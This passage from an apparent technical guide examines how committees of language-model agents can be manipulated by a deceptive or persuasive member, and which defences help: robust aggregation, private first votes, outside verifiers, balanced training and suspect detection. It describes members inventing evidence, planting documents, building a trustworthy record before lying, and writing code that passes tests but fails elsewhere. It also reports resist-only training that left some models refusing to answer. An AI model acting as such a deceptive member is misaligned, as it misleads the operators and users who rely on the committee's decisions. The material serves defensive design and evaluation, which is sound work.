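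A persuasive attacker is harder for all these filters to handle. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that when one of four members was a persuasive attacker, the honest members' accuracy was 46% with trimming, 37% with Self-Anchored Consensus and 32% with confidence weighting, compared with about 68% without an attack.

### Coordination without a leader

Many agreement protocols make one member the leader, who proposes an answer for the others to accept or reject by vote. A hostile leader can waste a round, and several hostile leaders in a row can cause long delays. An honest leader with a mediocre answer can also win the vote even when another member has a better one.

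Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describe a design called DecentLLMs that has no leader and divides its members into workers and evaluators:

1. The workers answer the question separately, without reading each other's answers.
2. Each worker signs its answer and sends it through a protocol that ensures all honest evaluators receive the same text, even if the worker tries to send different versions.
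3. Each evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency.
4. The evaluators exchange their scores through the same kind of protocol.
5. Each evaluator combines the scores for each answer using the geometric median, the same rule as in RoPoLL, and selects the answer with the highest combined score.

All honest evaluators have the same scores and apply the same rule, so they select the same answer. The design assumes an honest majority in each group and a known limit on how long messages take to arrive.

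DecentLLMs answered 71% of 100 difficult exam questions correctly, compared with 64% for a leader that needed two-thirds of the votes and 50% for one that needed a simple majority. The comparison favors DecentLLMs because Jo and Park assumed that each leader proposed the lowest-ranked answer that could still win. The evaluators also included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, which were more capable than the workers and might have done better by answering the questions themselves.

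The design's advantage in speed is more convincing. It took about 221 seconds to reach agreement regardless of how many members were hostile, while the leader-based designs took steadily longer with each additional hostile leader. That comparison assumes the worst case, in which the hostile leaders serve consecutively.

Jo and Park also tested how many hostile evaluators the design could withstand. Eight honest evaluators scored ten answers to one question, and hostile evaluators gave full marks to a hostile worker's answer and zero to all the others. The committee still chose an honest worker's answer with six hostile evaluators, but with seven, fewer than half of the 15 evaluators, it chose the hostile worker's answer.

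The geometric median limits how far hostile scores can move the result, but it doesn't guarantee that the best answer stays on top. By the measure used for RoPoLL, with six hostile evaluators out of 14, the combined score can be up to 1.51 times as far from the true score as the honest scores are. With seven out of 15, it can be up to 2.07 times as far. Honest evaluators often disagreed widely, which made this worse. For example, they gave one correct answer total scores ranging from 19 to 100. When honest scores are this scattered, seven identical hostile scores can pull the geometric median more strongly than eight honest ones.

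A simpler rule would have kept the hostile worker's answer from winning in this case. If the program had added each evaluator's five scores and taken the ordinary median of the totals, then with seven hostile evaluators the two best honest answers would each have received 66 out of 100, and the hostile worker's answer 39.

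## Giving the last word to one model

When members write free text, such as a diagnosis or a code review, a program can't take the median as it could with scores, so many designs leave the decision to a final decider. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), four models each answered a clinical case, then ranked all four answers without seeing which model had written each. A chair, the group's highest-ranked model on a public leaderboard, read the case, the answers and the reviews, and wrote the final answer.

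### Why designers prefer a judgement to a count

Some designers want one model to make the final decision even where they could hold a vote. *pAI/MSc* (2026) describes a research system in which three models draft and criticise each other's work and a fourth merges the best parts. The paper rejects majority rule because it would lead to "the blandest common denominator".

A decider can also choose a right answer that most members missed. In *PoTRE* (2026), a final model recovered 22% to 41% of the right answers that a group of four had outvoted, while a majority vote recovers none by definition. In *The Majority is not always right* (2025), a small model trained to merge other models' solutions beat majority voting on all four benchmarks.

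Recovery rates don't count the correct majorities that a decider overturns. *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) found that the minority was right in about one in four split votes in debates among three different models. Suppose the majority is right in the other three quarters, and a decider sides with 40% of the correct minorities. It gains 10 correct answers per 100 split votes, but loses that gain if it also overturns 13.3% of the correct majorities. In these debates, a language model with the power to overturn the vote did more harm than good. A small conventional classifier, trained on patterns in the debate logs, was right 81.2% of the time when it overturned the majority.

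A decider also lets a manipulated member win by persuading only one model, instead of two of the four honest members.

### One decider and five peers

Ko, Shin and colleagues measured this risk in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. A decider answered multiple-choice questions after reading five peers' answers, each with a one-sentence reason. Between zero and five of the peers argued for the same wrong answer, inventing evidence if necessary. In the main test, the decider and its peers were all copies of one model.

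The questions came from three benchmarks. BBQ uses short scenes to test for social bias, MMLU-Pro has hard knowledge questions with ten options, and MetaTool tests whether a model can tell when a task needs an external tool and which one. The table shows the decider's accuracy on BBQ questions about gender where the scene doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is "unknown".

| Decider | 0 hostile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
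|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 97.9% | 91.4% | 78.1% | 61.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 93.7% | 56.5% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.2% | 81.0% | 35.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.2% | 94.8% | 88.9% | 61.0% | 16.7% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 97.4% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 82.7% | 38.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97.5% | 96.8% | 92.7% | 67.8% | 48.9% | 42.2% |

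Most models withstood one or two hostile peers, but their accuracy collapsed with three. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B, the smallest of the openly available models, declined with the first hostile peer. The threshold was lower on some other tasks. When the BBQ scene contained the answer, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell from 81.4% with one hostile peer to 65.1% with two. In one such scene, a witness said that a man had started a fight by throwing a bottle at a bartender. Facing three hostile peers, the model answered that nobody could tell who had started it, and cited the majority of the responses.

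Three hostile peers that agree always win a majority vote among five, so these results don't show that counting votes would have been safer. Comparing the decider with the same model working alone is more useful. On MMLU-Pro's science, mathematics and engineering questions, GPT-4o was right 46.8% of the time alone and 53.8% with five honest peers. With one, two and three hostile peers, it scored 51.0%, 47.8% and 41.2%, so consulting the group improved its accuracy until the hostile peers had a majority. Qwen2.5 7B scored 36.5% both alone and with honest peers, so consulting the group exposed it to hostile peers without making it more accurate.

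The instructions probably increased the effect. Under them, the decider had to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents" without explaining its choice, so some of the apparent conformity may be obedience. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, was also affected. On BBQ questions about race where the scene doesn't give the answer, its accuracy fell from 98.6% with two hostile copies of GPT-4o to 66.8% with three.

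The models were already old when the paper appeared in April 2026. *pAI/MSc*, from the same month, used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro by default. The percentages are so a poor guide to current deciders, but newer ones have a related weakness. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, that wrote a final answer from one worker's report. When someone had misled the worker, the deciders nearly always repeated its error, but they never did so when they could also read the source. They had no honest report to compare with the misled worker's, so a committee's decider would probably do better.

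### What a hostile peer can write

A single hostile peer lowered accuracy more when its argument was longer. Ko and colleagues lengthened the argument from one sentence to three paragraphs (roughly 50 to 250 words) while keeping the honest peers to one sentence. Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on BBQ questions with a clear answer, but barely changed on those without one and fell by less than 2 points on MMLU-Pro. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points on all the BBQ questions. A longer argument can also contain more claims, so the test doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content.

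More capable adversaries were usually more persuasive. With Qwen2.5 7B as the decider, accuracy on BBQ was 88.9% against one hostile copy of itself and 84.4% against one hostile GPT-4o. With three hostile peers instead of one, accuracy fell to 75.0% and 67.0%, respectively. In one case, a single Qwen2.5 14B peer swayed the smaller model despite four honest peers.

Three copies of Qwen2.5 14B misled a decider running the same model more often than three copies of GPT-4o did, so capability was not the only factor. Ko and colleagues suggest that models are more easily swayed by text in their own style. If so, an attacker who knows which model makes the decision can gain an advantage by using the same one.

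They also told hostile peers to stress their own expertise, present formal logic and evidence, or appeal to emotion. With three hostile peers, none of these styles lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy further, and some slightly raised it. Qwen2.5 14B did worse on all types of MMLU-Pro question when the peers appealed to expertise or logic. On BBQ questions, all three styles lowered its accuracy by up to 7 points when the scene didn't give the answer, but had no effect when it did. Length had the opposite pattern on BBQ, so a decider that resists one kind of pressure may still yield to another. These style effects were in addition to the effect of a hostile majority, and a lone manipulated member might have less influence.

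### One deceptive member in a layered group

In a mixture of agents, one layer of models answers the question, each later layer reads the previous layer's answers and writes improved ones, and a final model, the aggregator, combines them. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) tested a group with two layers of three models each, plus an aggregator.

The experiment used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 varied requests. A grading model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that a model's answers win, adjusted for their length. Llama 3.1 70B had a win rate of 38.1% alone and 49.2% as the aggregator for six honest models. When one of the six was deceptive, the win rate fell to 37.9%, which eliminated the benefit of using the group.

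The deceptive model in that test was the strongest one, Llama 3.1 405B. Turning it from honest to deceptive lowered the score by 11.3 points, while doing the same to an 8-billion-parameter model lowered it by 7.0. Larger aggregators wrote better answers to these requests, but the deceptive member lowered their scores about as much as those of smaller aggregators.

A model that writes the final answer in free text can also mix true and false answers. In one example, the models were asked which soil suits cacti. Two models in the second layer recommended a mix that drains well, while the deceptive one cited invented studies in favour of clay. The aggregator called the question an ongoing debate and suggested a balance between the two soils. A majority vote would have chosen the right advice by two to one.

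The worst losses came on questions about a long story, where each member saw a different part of the text and the aggregator saw none. With Mixtral as the aggregator, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 44.3% when one second-layer member argued against the right answer. The honest members knew the right answers in advance, so the 92.8% is unrealistically high. But removing the deceptive member, along with its part of the story, raised accuracy by 15 to 45 points across four tests, so losing that evidence did less harm than receiving a deceptive account of it.

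### Defences borrowed from Venice

The Republic of Venice elected its doge, or head of state, by alternating secret votes with drawing lots, so that no family could control the outcome. Wolf and colleagues adapted this idea to the three answers that reach the aggregator. Some of their defences use clustering, in which a program converts each text into numbers that represent its meaning and sorts the texts into two groups. The table shows accuracy in the test with Mixtral.

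| Defence | What happens to the three answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | The aggregator reads all three | 44% |
| Dropout and vote | The aggregator answers once for each of the seven possible selections, and a program takes the most common result | 61% |
| Dropout and cluster | A program clusters those seven results, and the aggregator reads the larger group | 80% |
| Cluster and filter | A program clusters the three answers, and the aggregator reads the larger group | 82% |
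| Cluster and prompt | The aggregator reads all three and learns which group each belongs to | 55% |

Of the seven selections in the dropout defence, three contain only honest answers, one contains only the deceptive answer, and three are mixed. If the honest selections always lead to the right result, the deceptive member must win all three mixed ones to win the vote. Wolf and colleagues therefore put the chance of a right decision at 1 − *p*<sup>3</sup>, where *p* is the chance that the deceptive member wins any one mixed selection. The deceptive member won half the time without a defence. Setting *p* to 0.5 gives 87.5%, far above the measured 61%. The formula assumes the three results are independent, although the mixed selections share the same deceptive text. Smaller selections also contained less of the story, so even the honest ones could lead to a wrong result.

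On AlpacaEval, both defences that removed the smaller cluster brought the win rate back to about 50%, fully offsetting the attack. Telling the aggregator about the clusters was much less effective in the story test, probably because the aggregator could still read the deceptive argument.

The filter drops an answer even when all three members are honest, because sorting three different answers into two groups always leaves one alone. The dropped answer may be the correct minority view that the decider was supposed to choose. The filter could also keep false answers if two deceptive members agree and form the larger group, or if a false answer differs from the honest ones in only one figure and is grouped with them.

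### Where a count is possible

Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, compared counts with judgements when one of three models always argued against the truth. The models discussed each question for three rounds.

| Rule | Yes-or-no claims | Medical research | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.3% | 44.2% | 67.1% |
| Mixture of agents | 56.1% | 38.0% | 73.3% |
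| Count weighted by past accuracy | 81.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% |

Reading the arguments improved results on general knowledge but worsened them on medical research. The weighted count uses only which answers each member proposed, challenged or accepted, and leaves out the arguments. In its simplest form, for yes-or-no questions, a member that has been right with probability *μ* gets a weight of log(*μ*/(1 − *μ*)). A member that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, while one that is right 20% of the time has a weight of −1.39, so its support counts against an answer.

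The method needs about 25 questions with known answers, and it cannot detect a hostile member that answers those correctly.

When the possible answers are few and fixed, as with the tram claim, an operator worried about manipulation should count the models' answers in code. The drawback is that a minority loses even when it is right. A model can still write the explanation for readers, as long as it cannot change the verdict.

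### Limiting a decider that has to read free text

If the answers can't be counted, the operator can show the decider only each member's conclusion and the evidence for it. This leaves less room for persuasion, but the decider may miss reasoning that exposes an error. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) tested a related design that records what to use from three answers before writing the final one. The design kept 51.1% of the useful points that only one answer had made, compared with 43.7% for direct merging, but its overall score was 1.7 points lower on a subset of 68 tasks. The decider should always have the source documents, because they reliably prevented errors in the tests by Wang and Mannby.

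Keeping answers equal in length stops one member from swamping the others. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose the longer summary in about 74% of the comparisons they decided. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no preference for length among 21 judges on another task, but warns against generalising from this result. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges tested preferred it at least 88% of the time. A strict length limit would remove that extra content.

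Shuffling the order prevents a manipulated member from reserving the best position, but it doesn't stop the decider from favouring that position. After shuffling, the first piece of evidence still had the most influence on both models in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026). In *Replacing Training with Memory* (2026), a model that read the same eight database queries in two different orders chose the same one only 19% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Combining choices from several orders raised this to 29%. The result of a single shuffle therefore depends partly on luck, and using several takes more computation. Ko and colleagues shuffled the peers' answers and identified agents to the decider only by number, but neither measure prevented the collapses they found.

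The operator can also use several deciders, preferably different models, so that one false report is less likely to mislead them all. Three deciders triple the computation in the final step, and if each writes a full report, the operator has to combine three texts. It works better if each decider returns a short verdict or a score, because a program can count the verdicts or take the median of the scores, but the committee then needs another way to produce its written answer.

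## Adding safeguards: private votes, outside checks and the removal of suspects

Robust aggregation rules, anonymised messages and message filters limit how much one member can sway a committee. They don't reveal when discussion has turned a correct majority into an incorrect one, or when all the members agree on something false. To catch such failures, an operator can start by recording each member's answer before the discussion.

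### Private first votes

A program can store each member's private first vote and compare the first majority with the final one. In the tram committee, the vote went from three to two for "true" on the first ballot to three to two for "false" on the last, so the program would hold the claim for a person to check.

Suppose E can talk the other four members into anything, so that the committee is wrong every time without the comparison. With the comparison, a false answer gets through only if the private majority was also wrong, which happens 18.1% of the time when the four honest members are each right 80% of the time. E can still send the other 81.9% of claims to a person, so the safeguard replaces those wrong decisions with extra work for the reviewer. It also delays good decisions, because the program holds a claim whenever an honest member has corrected a wrong majority.

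In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) measured how much information the first votes contain. Three copies of a model, each playing a medical specialist, answered exam questions separately, read a report summarising all three analyses, and voted again. The researchers tested three openly available models in English and Vietnamese. In every test, consultation made unanimous answers more common but less accurate. On the English questions, committees that ended up unanimous were right 81% to 94% of the time if they had agreed from the start, but only 58% to 63% of the time if they had first split two to one, and the final votes alone don't show which of these happened.

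The researchers tested how well agreement identifies errors by pairing right final answers with wrong ones and counting how often the wrong answer had less agreement among the votes. Ties counted as half, so chance would give 50%. Votes before consultation scored 62% to 69%, and votes after it scored 54% to 57%. With no referrals, 16.7% of Qwen3 32B's English answers would be wrong. If a hospital referred the least certain 20% to a clinician, using the first votes to choose them would leave 10.2% of the remaining answers wrong, and using the final votes would leave 15.5% wrong.

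The signal disappeared because members switched to the majority's answer almost as often when they were right as when they were wrong. Lone dissenters with the right answer adopted the majority's wrong one in 59% to 72% of cases, and those with a wrong answer switched in 63% to 78%. In a simulation where only wrong dissenters switched, just as many committees became unanimous, but the score stayed between 61% and 68%.

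First votes cost nothing extra if members already answer before they talk, and they can save money. When the committee skipped consultation after a unanimous first vote, it needed 4.5 to 7.0 model calls per question instead of nine, and accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. A manipulated member can prevent this saving by always dissenting, which forces a discussion it can try to influence. In a committee of five with one member that always votes wrongly, the first vote is unanimous 0.2% of the time, but at least four members agree 43.7% of the time. An operator worried about manipulation should therefore skip the discussion when at least four of the five votes match.

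An operator can also keep asking in private once the discussion has begun. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, asked each member for its answer in a separate query after telling it that nobody else would see the reply. If a member's private answer differs from its public one, the group is missing some of its dissent. In their mathematical model, a small minority that is right changes in size each round by a factor of

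$$\Lambda = 1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma$$

Here *c* is the chance that a member that disagrees with the majority repeats the majority's answer in public, and *a* is the chance that it then adopts this answer in private too. The net correction rate, *γ*, is how much more often visible dissent leads members to the right answer than away from it. The minority grows only if *c* is below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). If *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, the limit is 0.55. The minority then grows by 27% per round when *c* is 0.3 and shrinks by 17% when *c* is 0.7.

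In tests where members had to pool private clues, discussion helped more when they were told to answer honestly. But when the researchers forced members running on four different models to voice all dissent, only GPT-4o-mini benefited, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private. Reasoning models hid less dissent but were more likely to adopt the majority's answer privately, so asking them in private would reveal little. Private questions would not expose a manipulated member either, since that member can repeat its false answer.

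### Rules for accepting a change

A reversed majority may be a correction or a mistake. To tell them apart, an operator can require any member that changes its vote to cite checkable evidence. C could switch to "false" only by citing a row in the cost table, and a program could confirm that the row exists and contains the figure C gives. E's argument that the apparent overrun comes from confusing two budgets would not be enough without a supporting document.

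This rule works better if the first votes come with evidence. *Seeing Before Agreeing* (2026) describes a protocol for questions about images in which each member answers independently and includes its reasons, boxes around the parts of the image it relied on, and a short claim about what those parts show. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) found that misreadings of case material usually began at the first reading and often persisted in later steps. It advises clinicians to check the symptoms, laboratory values and image findings that each agent reports against the original case before considering that agent's conclusion.

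Telling members to revise only when the source supports the change is a weaker safeguard. In Tang and Lin's tests, it helped much less once the objector gave an argument.

New evidence makes more difference. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a program searched for evidence against the unanimous answers of medical committees and told the members to change an answer only if the evidence warranted it. The members abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of their wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of their right ones. The same instruction without the evidence changed nothing. Even if every abandoned wrong answer became right, the search would raise accuracy only if less than 72% of the unanimous answers were right to begin with, at the least favorable of these rates, or less than 89%, at the most favorable. The search is therefore most useful on hard questions. An attacker who can plant documents where the program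 searches could use it to mislead the committee.

Several members may also cite evidence that comes from a single source. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), where groups had to combine facts held by different members, deception by one holder of key evidence did serious damage. The paper advises designers to distinguish first-hand evidence from repetition. *ECMR* (2026) turns this into a risk score:

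$$r = g\,(1-H)(1-I)$$

The risk score rises with the concentration of the answers (*g*) and falls with the variety of support for them (*H*) and the independence of the evidence (*I*). Suppose all five members answer "false", so *g* is 1. If they all repeat E's argument, *H* might be 0.2 and *I* 0.1, which gives a score of 0.72. If they cite separate documents and *H* and *I* are both 0.8, the score is 0.04. When the score is high, the system keeps the discussion open and can request an independent check.

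A manipulated member can still get around these rules by citing a real fact that misleads. A program can confirm that a row is in the table, but not that it is the right row for the claim.

### Checks against something outside the committee

The committee's answer is safer if it also has to pass a check that no member can influence, however persuasively it writes. For example, a proof checker tests every step of a formal proof, a test suite runs code and compares its output with the expected results, and a database supplies a recorded value to compare with the answer.

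*Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* (Bashir, Han and Shamszaman, 2025) tested an outside check in a simulated healthcare setting. A model playing a doctor answered 50 questions about common medicines after hearing from four assistants, all of which recommended the same wrong treatment. The attack succeeded 100% of the time against a doctor programmed to follow the assistants' consensus, and 98% against both a doctor told to respect the majority and one left to reason independently. The researchers then added a verifier that took no part in the discussion and compared the doctor's prescription with clinical guidelines. This reduced the attack's success rate to 0%.

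The result is a poor guide to how well a real verifier would work. The verifier had access to the reference answers used for scoring, so its perfect record was largely guaranteed. The researchers also counted any difference in dose as a successful attack, so the independent doctor could fail even if it chose the right medicine. Still, the experiment illustrates how an outside check can stop a false answer that every adviser supports, which no voting rule can do.

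A real verifier will make mistakes. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong answers but also rejects 5% of right ones. In the same committee of five with one manipulated member, it cuts the wrong answers that get through from 18.1% to 1.8% of all answers, and 97.7% of the accepted answers are right. A person has to review the roughly 20% of answers that the verifier rejects. These figures assume that the attacker cannot predict which wrong answers the verifier will miss.

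An attacker can often get past an outside check. A test suite covers only the cases its designers thought of, so a manipulated programmer can write code that passes every test and fails elsewhere. A proof checker confirms a formal statement, which may differ from the one the operator wanted to prove. Fraudulent proofs also got past the checks in the DeepMind experiment. A database may be out of date, or a member may have permission to edit it. If the verifier is a language model, it should see the answer and the reference material but not the discussion, because a manipulated member could use the discussion to try to persuade it too.

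Some questions can't be checked against an outside source. A newspaper can check the tram line's cost against published accounts, but it can't look up whether the line was worth building.

### Training members to resist and to accept correction

Without an outside check, the committee's decisions depend more on how its members respond to argument. A member that never changes its answer cannot be persuaded into a wrong one, but discussion also cannot correct its mistakes.

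In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models both to resist persuasion and to accept it. Two small models debated trivia questions. At each turn, the program tried several possible replies and scored each by how many right answers the reply contained or led to later in the debate. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of examples where a model should hold its position and where it should give way. For comparison, they trained other copies only to resist.

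In the table, the first figure is the share of right answers a model kept when another model argued against them. The second is the share of wrong answers it corrected when the other model was right.

| Model | Before training | Trained only to resist | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.3% / 65.6% | 64.7% / 22.4% | 53.0% / 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% / 59.2% | 54.7% / 19.4% | 61.7% / 60.2% |
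| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.5% / 61.5% | 50.7% / 13.7% | 80.4% / 68.7% |

Training only to resist made all three models much worse at accepting corrections, and it didn't help the largest model keep more of its right answers. In another test, some resist-only versions of the largest model refused to answer questions at all. Prompts can have a similar drawback. The stand-firm instruction that worked best for Hussain and Nielbo prevented more corrections than mistakes.

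At the rates in the table, challenging the untrained 70-billion-parameter model raises its accuracy only if fewer than 57% of its first answers are right. Balanced training raises this limit to 78%, while resist-only training lowers it to 22%. When the model discussed trivia with the untrained 8-billion-parameter one, balanced training of the larger model raised the pair's average accuracy from 71.7% to about 74% and made it depend much less on which model spoke first.

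Models that stay open to correction are easier to mislead when the other speaker always lies. When an adversary argued for false claims over several rounds, the largest model adopted them 60.8% of the time before training, 22.7% after balanced training and 15.1% after resist-only training. The trained 8-billion-parameter model tended to switch when it assigned the other answer a higher probability than its own, and the speaker's apparent confidence had no significant effect. A manipulated member would therefore gain little by sounding certain, but it could still succeed with a plausible false answer.

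*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) separates pressure from evidence more explicitly. A doctor who explains how the body processes a drug supplies evidence, while one who only says "as a doctor, you should agree with me" applies pressure. The researchers paired each question with two texts that supported opposite answers and added claims of authority at three levels. Training rewarded a model for giving the same answer with and without pressure. Because a model could earn that reward by ignoring both the pressure and the text, training separately rewarded it for following whichever text it had received.

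Both abilities improved in the tested models. On factual questions, for example, Mistral 7B's answers changed less between low and high pressure (0.032, down from 0.049, on a scale from 0 to 1) and differed more between opposing texts (0.384, up from 0.291). On a separate benchmark, the training reduced the models' tendency to follow a suggested wrong answer by up to 17 points.

The pressure in these tests came from users, so the benefit for committees is uncertain. A model trained to follow the text in front of it may also follow evidence that a manipulated member has invented, so this training doesn't replace checks on sources. Operators need access to a model's weights (its internal settings) or a training service to use these methods. Otherwise they have to rely on prompts or choose models that already behave well.

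### Finding and removing a suspect

A lone dissent on one question is almost no evidence of manipulation, so it is a poor reason to exclude a member. Five honest members that are each right 80% of the time disagree on 67% of questions. They split four to one on 41.6% of questions, compared with 43.5% if one of the five always votes wrongly.

A long voting record is more useful for detecting a member that lies all the time than one that lies rarely. An honest member of this committee votes against the majority on 18.6% of questions, and a member that always votes wrongly does so on 81.9%. A manipulated member that lies on only one question in a hundred and otherwise behaves like the others dissents on about 19.2%, which an operator could not distinguish from an honest record.

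Test questions with known answers have the same limitation. Suppose the operator mixes ten of them into the committee's work and excludes any member that gets fewer than five right. This rule always excludes a member that is always wrong, and excludes an honest member with 80% accuracy only 0.6% of the time. But a member that lies only about the tram company will pass unless a test question concerns the company. If it lies on a random 1% of questions, 50 test questions have a 39% chance of including at least one that it lies on. Even then, the lie would probably add only one wrong answer to the ten or so that an honest member gives.

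An attacker can build a good record by answering honestly, then use it to mislead other members on the question that matters. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, showed small models the past answers of two peers, one always right and the other always wrong, and then switched the peers' behaviour on the next question. Accuracy changed little in most tests, which suggests that the models had largely ignored the record. They then made models write a profile of each peer's reliability before seeing the new question. This raised the accuracy of an untrained Qwen2.5 3B model on mathematics problems from 56.7% to 67.6% when the reliable peer remained reliable. But the more a member relies on past performance, the more easily such an attacker can mislead it.

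Other detectors look for signs of manipulation instead of wrong answers. In *PropGuard* (2026), a model inspects a member's memory, incoming messages, tool results and reply, and compares the memory with the original task to find inserted text. It also identifies whether the problem started with the member, a neighbour's message or a tool. In the tram committee, this could distinguish E from C, which only believed E. The detector's instructions warn against flagging genuine uncertainty. However, if someone has tampered with the member's underlying model, its memory may look clean.

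*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes a detector that reads the models' internal activity. It partly corrects a member that looks slightly abnormal and strongly corrects one that looks badly compromised, so a false alarm does less harm than it would if the member were excluded. The tests included groups with up to 40% of their members compromised. The method requires access to the internal activity of every model, which companies that sell closed models generally don't provide.

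Removing an honest member by mistake can do more harm than removing no one. The table starts with a group of four honest members, each right 80% of the time, and one member that always votes for a wrong answer.

| Action | Right | Wrong | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove nobody | 81.9% | 18.1% | 0% |
| Remove the manipulated member | 81.9% | 2.7% | 15.4% |
| Remove an honest member | 51.2% | 10.4% | 38.4% |

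Even a correct removal doesn't undo the influence the member has already had. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, honest agents sometimes kept passing on false evidence after the deceiver left. An operator who removes a member during a discussion should therefore go back to the private first votes and delete the messages that followed. If a suspicion is too weak to justify removal, the operator can leave the committee unchanged and send the disputed answer to a person or an outside check.

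### Naming a member responsible for safety

Safeguards also fail if each member assumes that another is checking. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), teams of one manager and eight programmers built software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across five Claude models, the teams' software caught 24 percentage points fewer sepsis cases on average than a single agent's. Much of this gap depended on whether any agent tested the complete system, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

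Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points. When the manager also wrote a safety specification for the whole team, the gain was 32 points. Group chat and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. On a second task, a news recommender, the safety lead alone made little difference, but the lead and the specification together recovered about two thirds of the gap.

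All the agents in these tests were cooperative. A manipulated safety lead could do more damage than a manipulated ordinary member because it has more authority. The operator should therefore log the lead's changes and require the result to pass an outside check.

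## Testing a committee before relying on it

Operators have to test their own committees because published attack results are a poor guide to committees with different models, tasks and rules. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) reports tests in which one of three agents deliberately gave wrong answers, and accuracy fell by 2.9 to 10 percentage points depending on how the system organised the agents.

The example here is a committee of five models that settles prediction-market questions. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and the committee rules on whether it did. The design follows *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), in which three models ruled on 1,189 finished questions from Kalshi, a US exchange. The models came from DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI (Kota calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 nano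 in some places and GPT-4o in others). All three read the same packet of up to ten web sources, then answered yes or no and gave a confidence from 0 to 1. Kota tested neither a manipulated member nor a committee of five, so the costs and five-member figures below are illustrative.

### State the decision and the cost of each error

The committee can settle a question as "yes" or "no", or send it to a person. Suppose a wrong settlement costs the exchange $1,000, whether it is "yes" or "no", and a person's review costs $50 and is always right. Automatic settlement is then worthwhile only where the committee is wrong less than 5% of the time (50 ÷ 1,000). The table applies these costs to Kota's results, where "high confidence" means an average above 0.91.

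| Private votes of the three models | Questions | Wrong | Cost of settling automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 2.1% | $21 |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 24.6% | $246 |
| Split two to one | 211 | 42.2% | $422 |

Settling a question automatically costs less than reviewing it only in the first group. Settling that group automatically and sending the other 626 questions to people would cost an average of about $36 per question, compared with $50 for reviewing everything and $171 for settling everything by majority. If a wrong settlement cost $100,000, the committee would have to be wrong less than 0.05% of the time for automatic settlement to cost less than a review, and people should settle the question instead.

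Kota chose the confidence cutoff on the same questions used to measure its accuracy, which can make the cutoff look more accurate than it is. An operator should choose the cutoff on one set of questions and check it on another. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses an exact upper bound for the error rate among cases that a model decides without help. With 12 errors in 563 new questions, that bound would be 3.4% at 95% confidence, below the 5% limit.

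### Measure each member, then the honest committee

The next step is to run each member alone on past questions and store every answer and confidence level. The questions should concern events after the models' training data ends, so that the data doesn't contain the outcomes. Kota's models were individually right 81.2% to 82.4% of the time. A majority of their private votes was right 82.9% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 83.4% of the time. Because the models shared many errors, both results were well below the roughly 91% expected if their errors were independent.

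The weighted committee beat the best single model by only 12 questions, while using three answers per question instead of one. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group of models beat one answer from a single model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model answered several times and its answers were put to a vote.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a formula for a comparison at equal cost. Suppose *K* members each answer *T* times, counting the private first answer, and read the others' latest messages before each later answer. If *r* is the length of an answer divided by the combined length of the prompt and the answer, the discussion uses as many tokens as this number of separate answers:

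$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r$$

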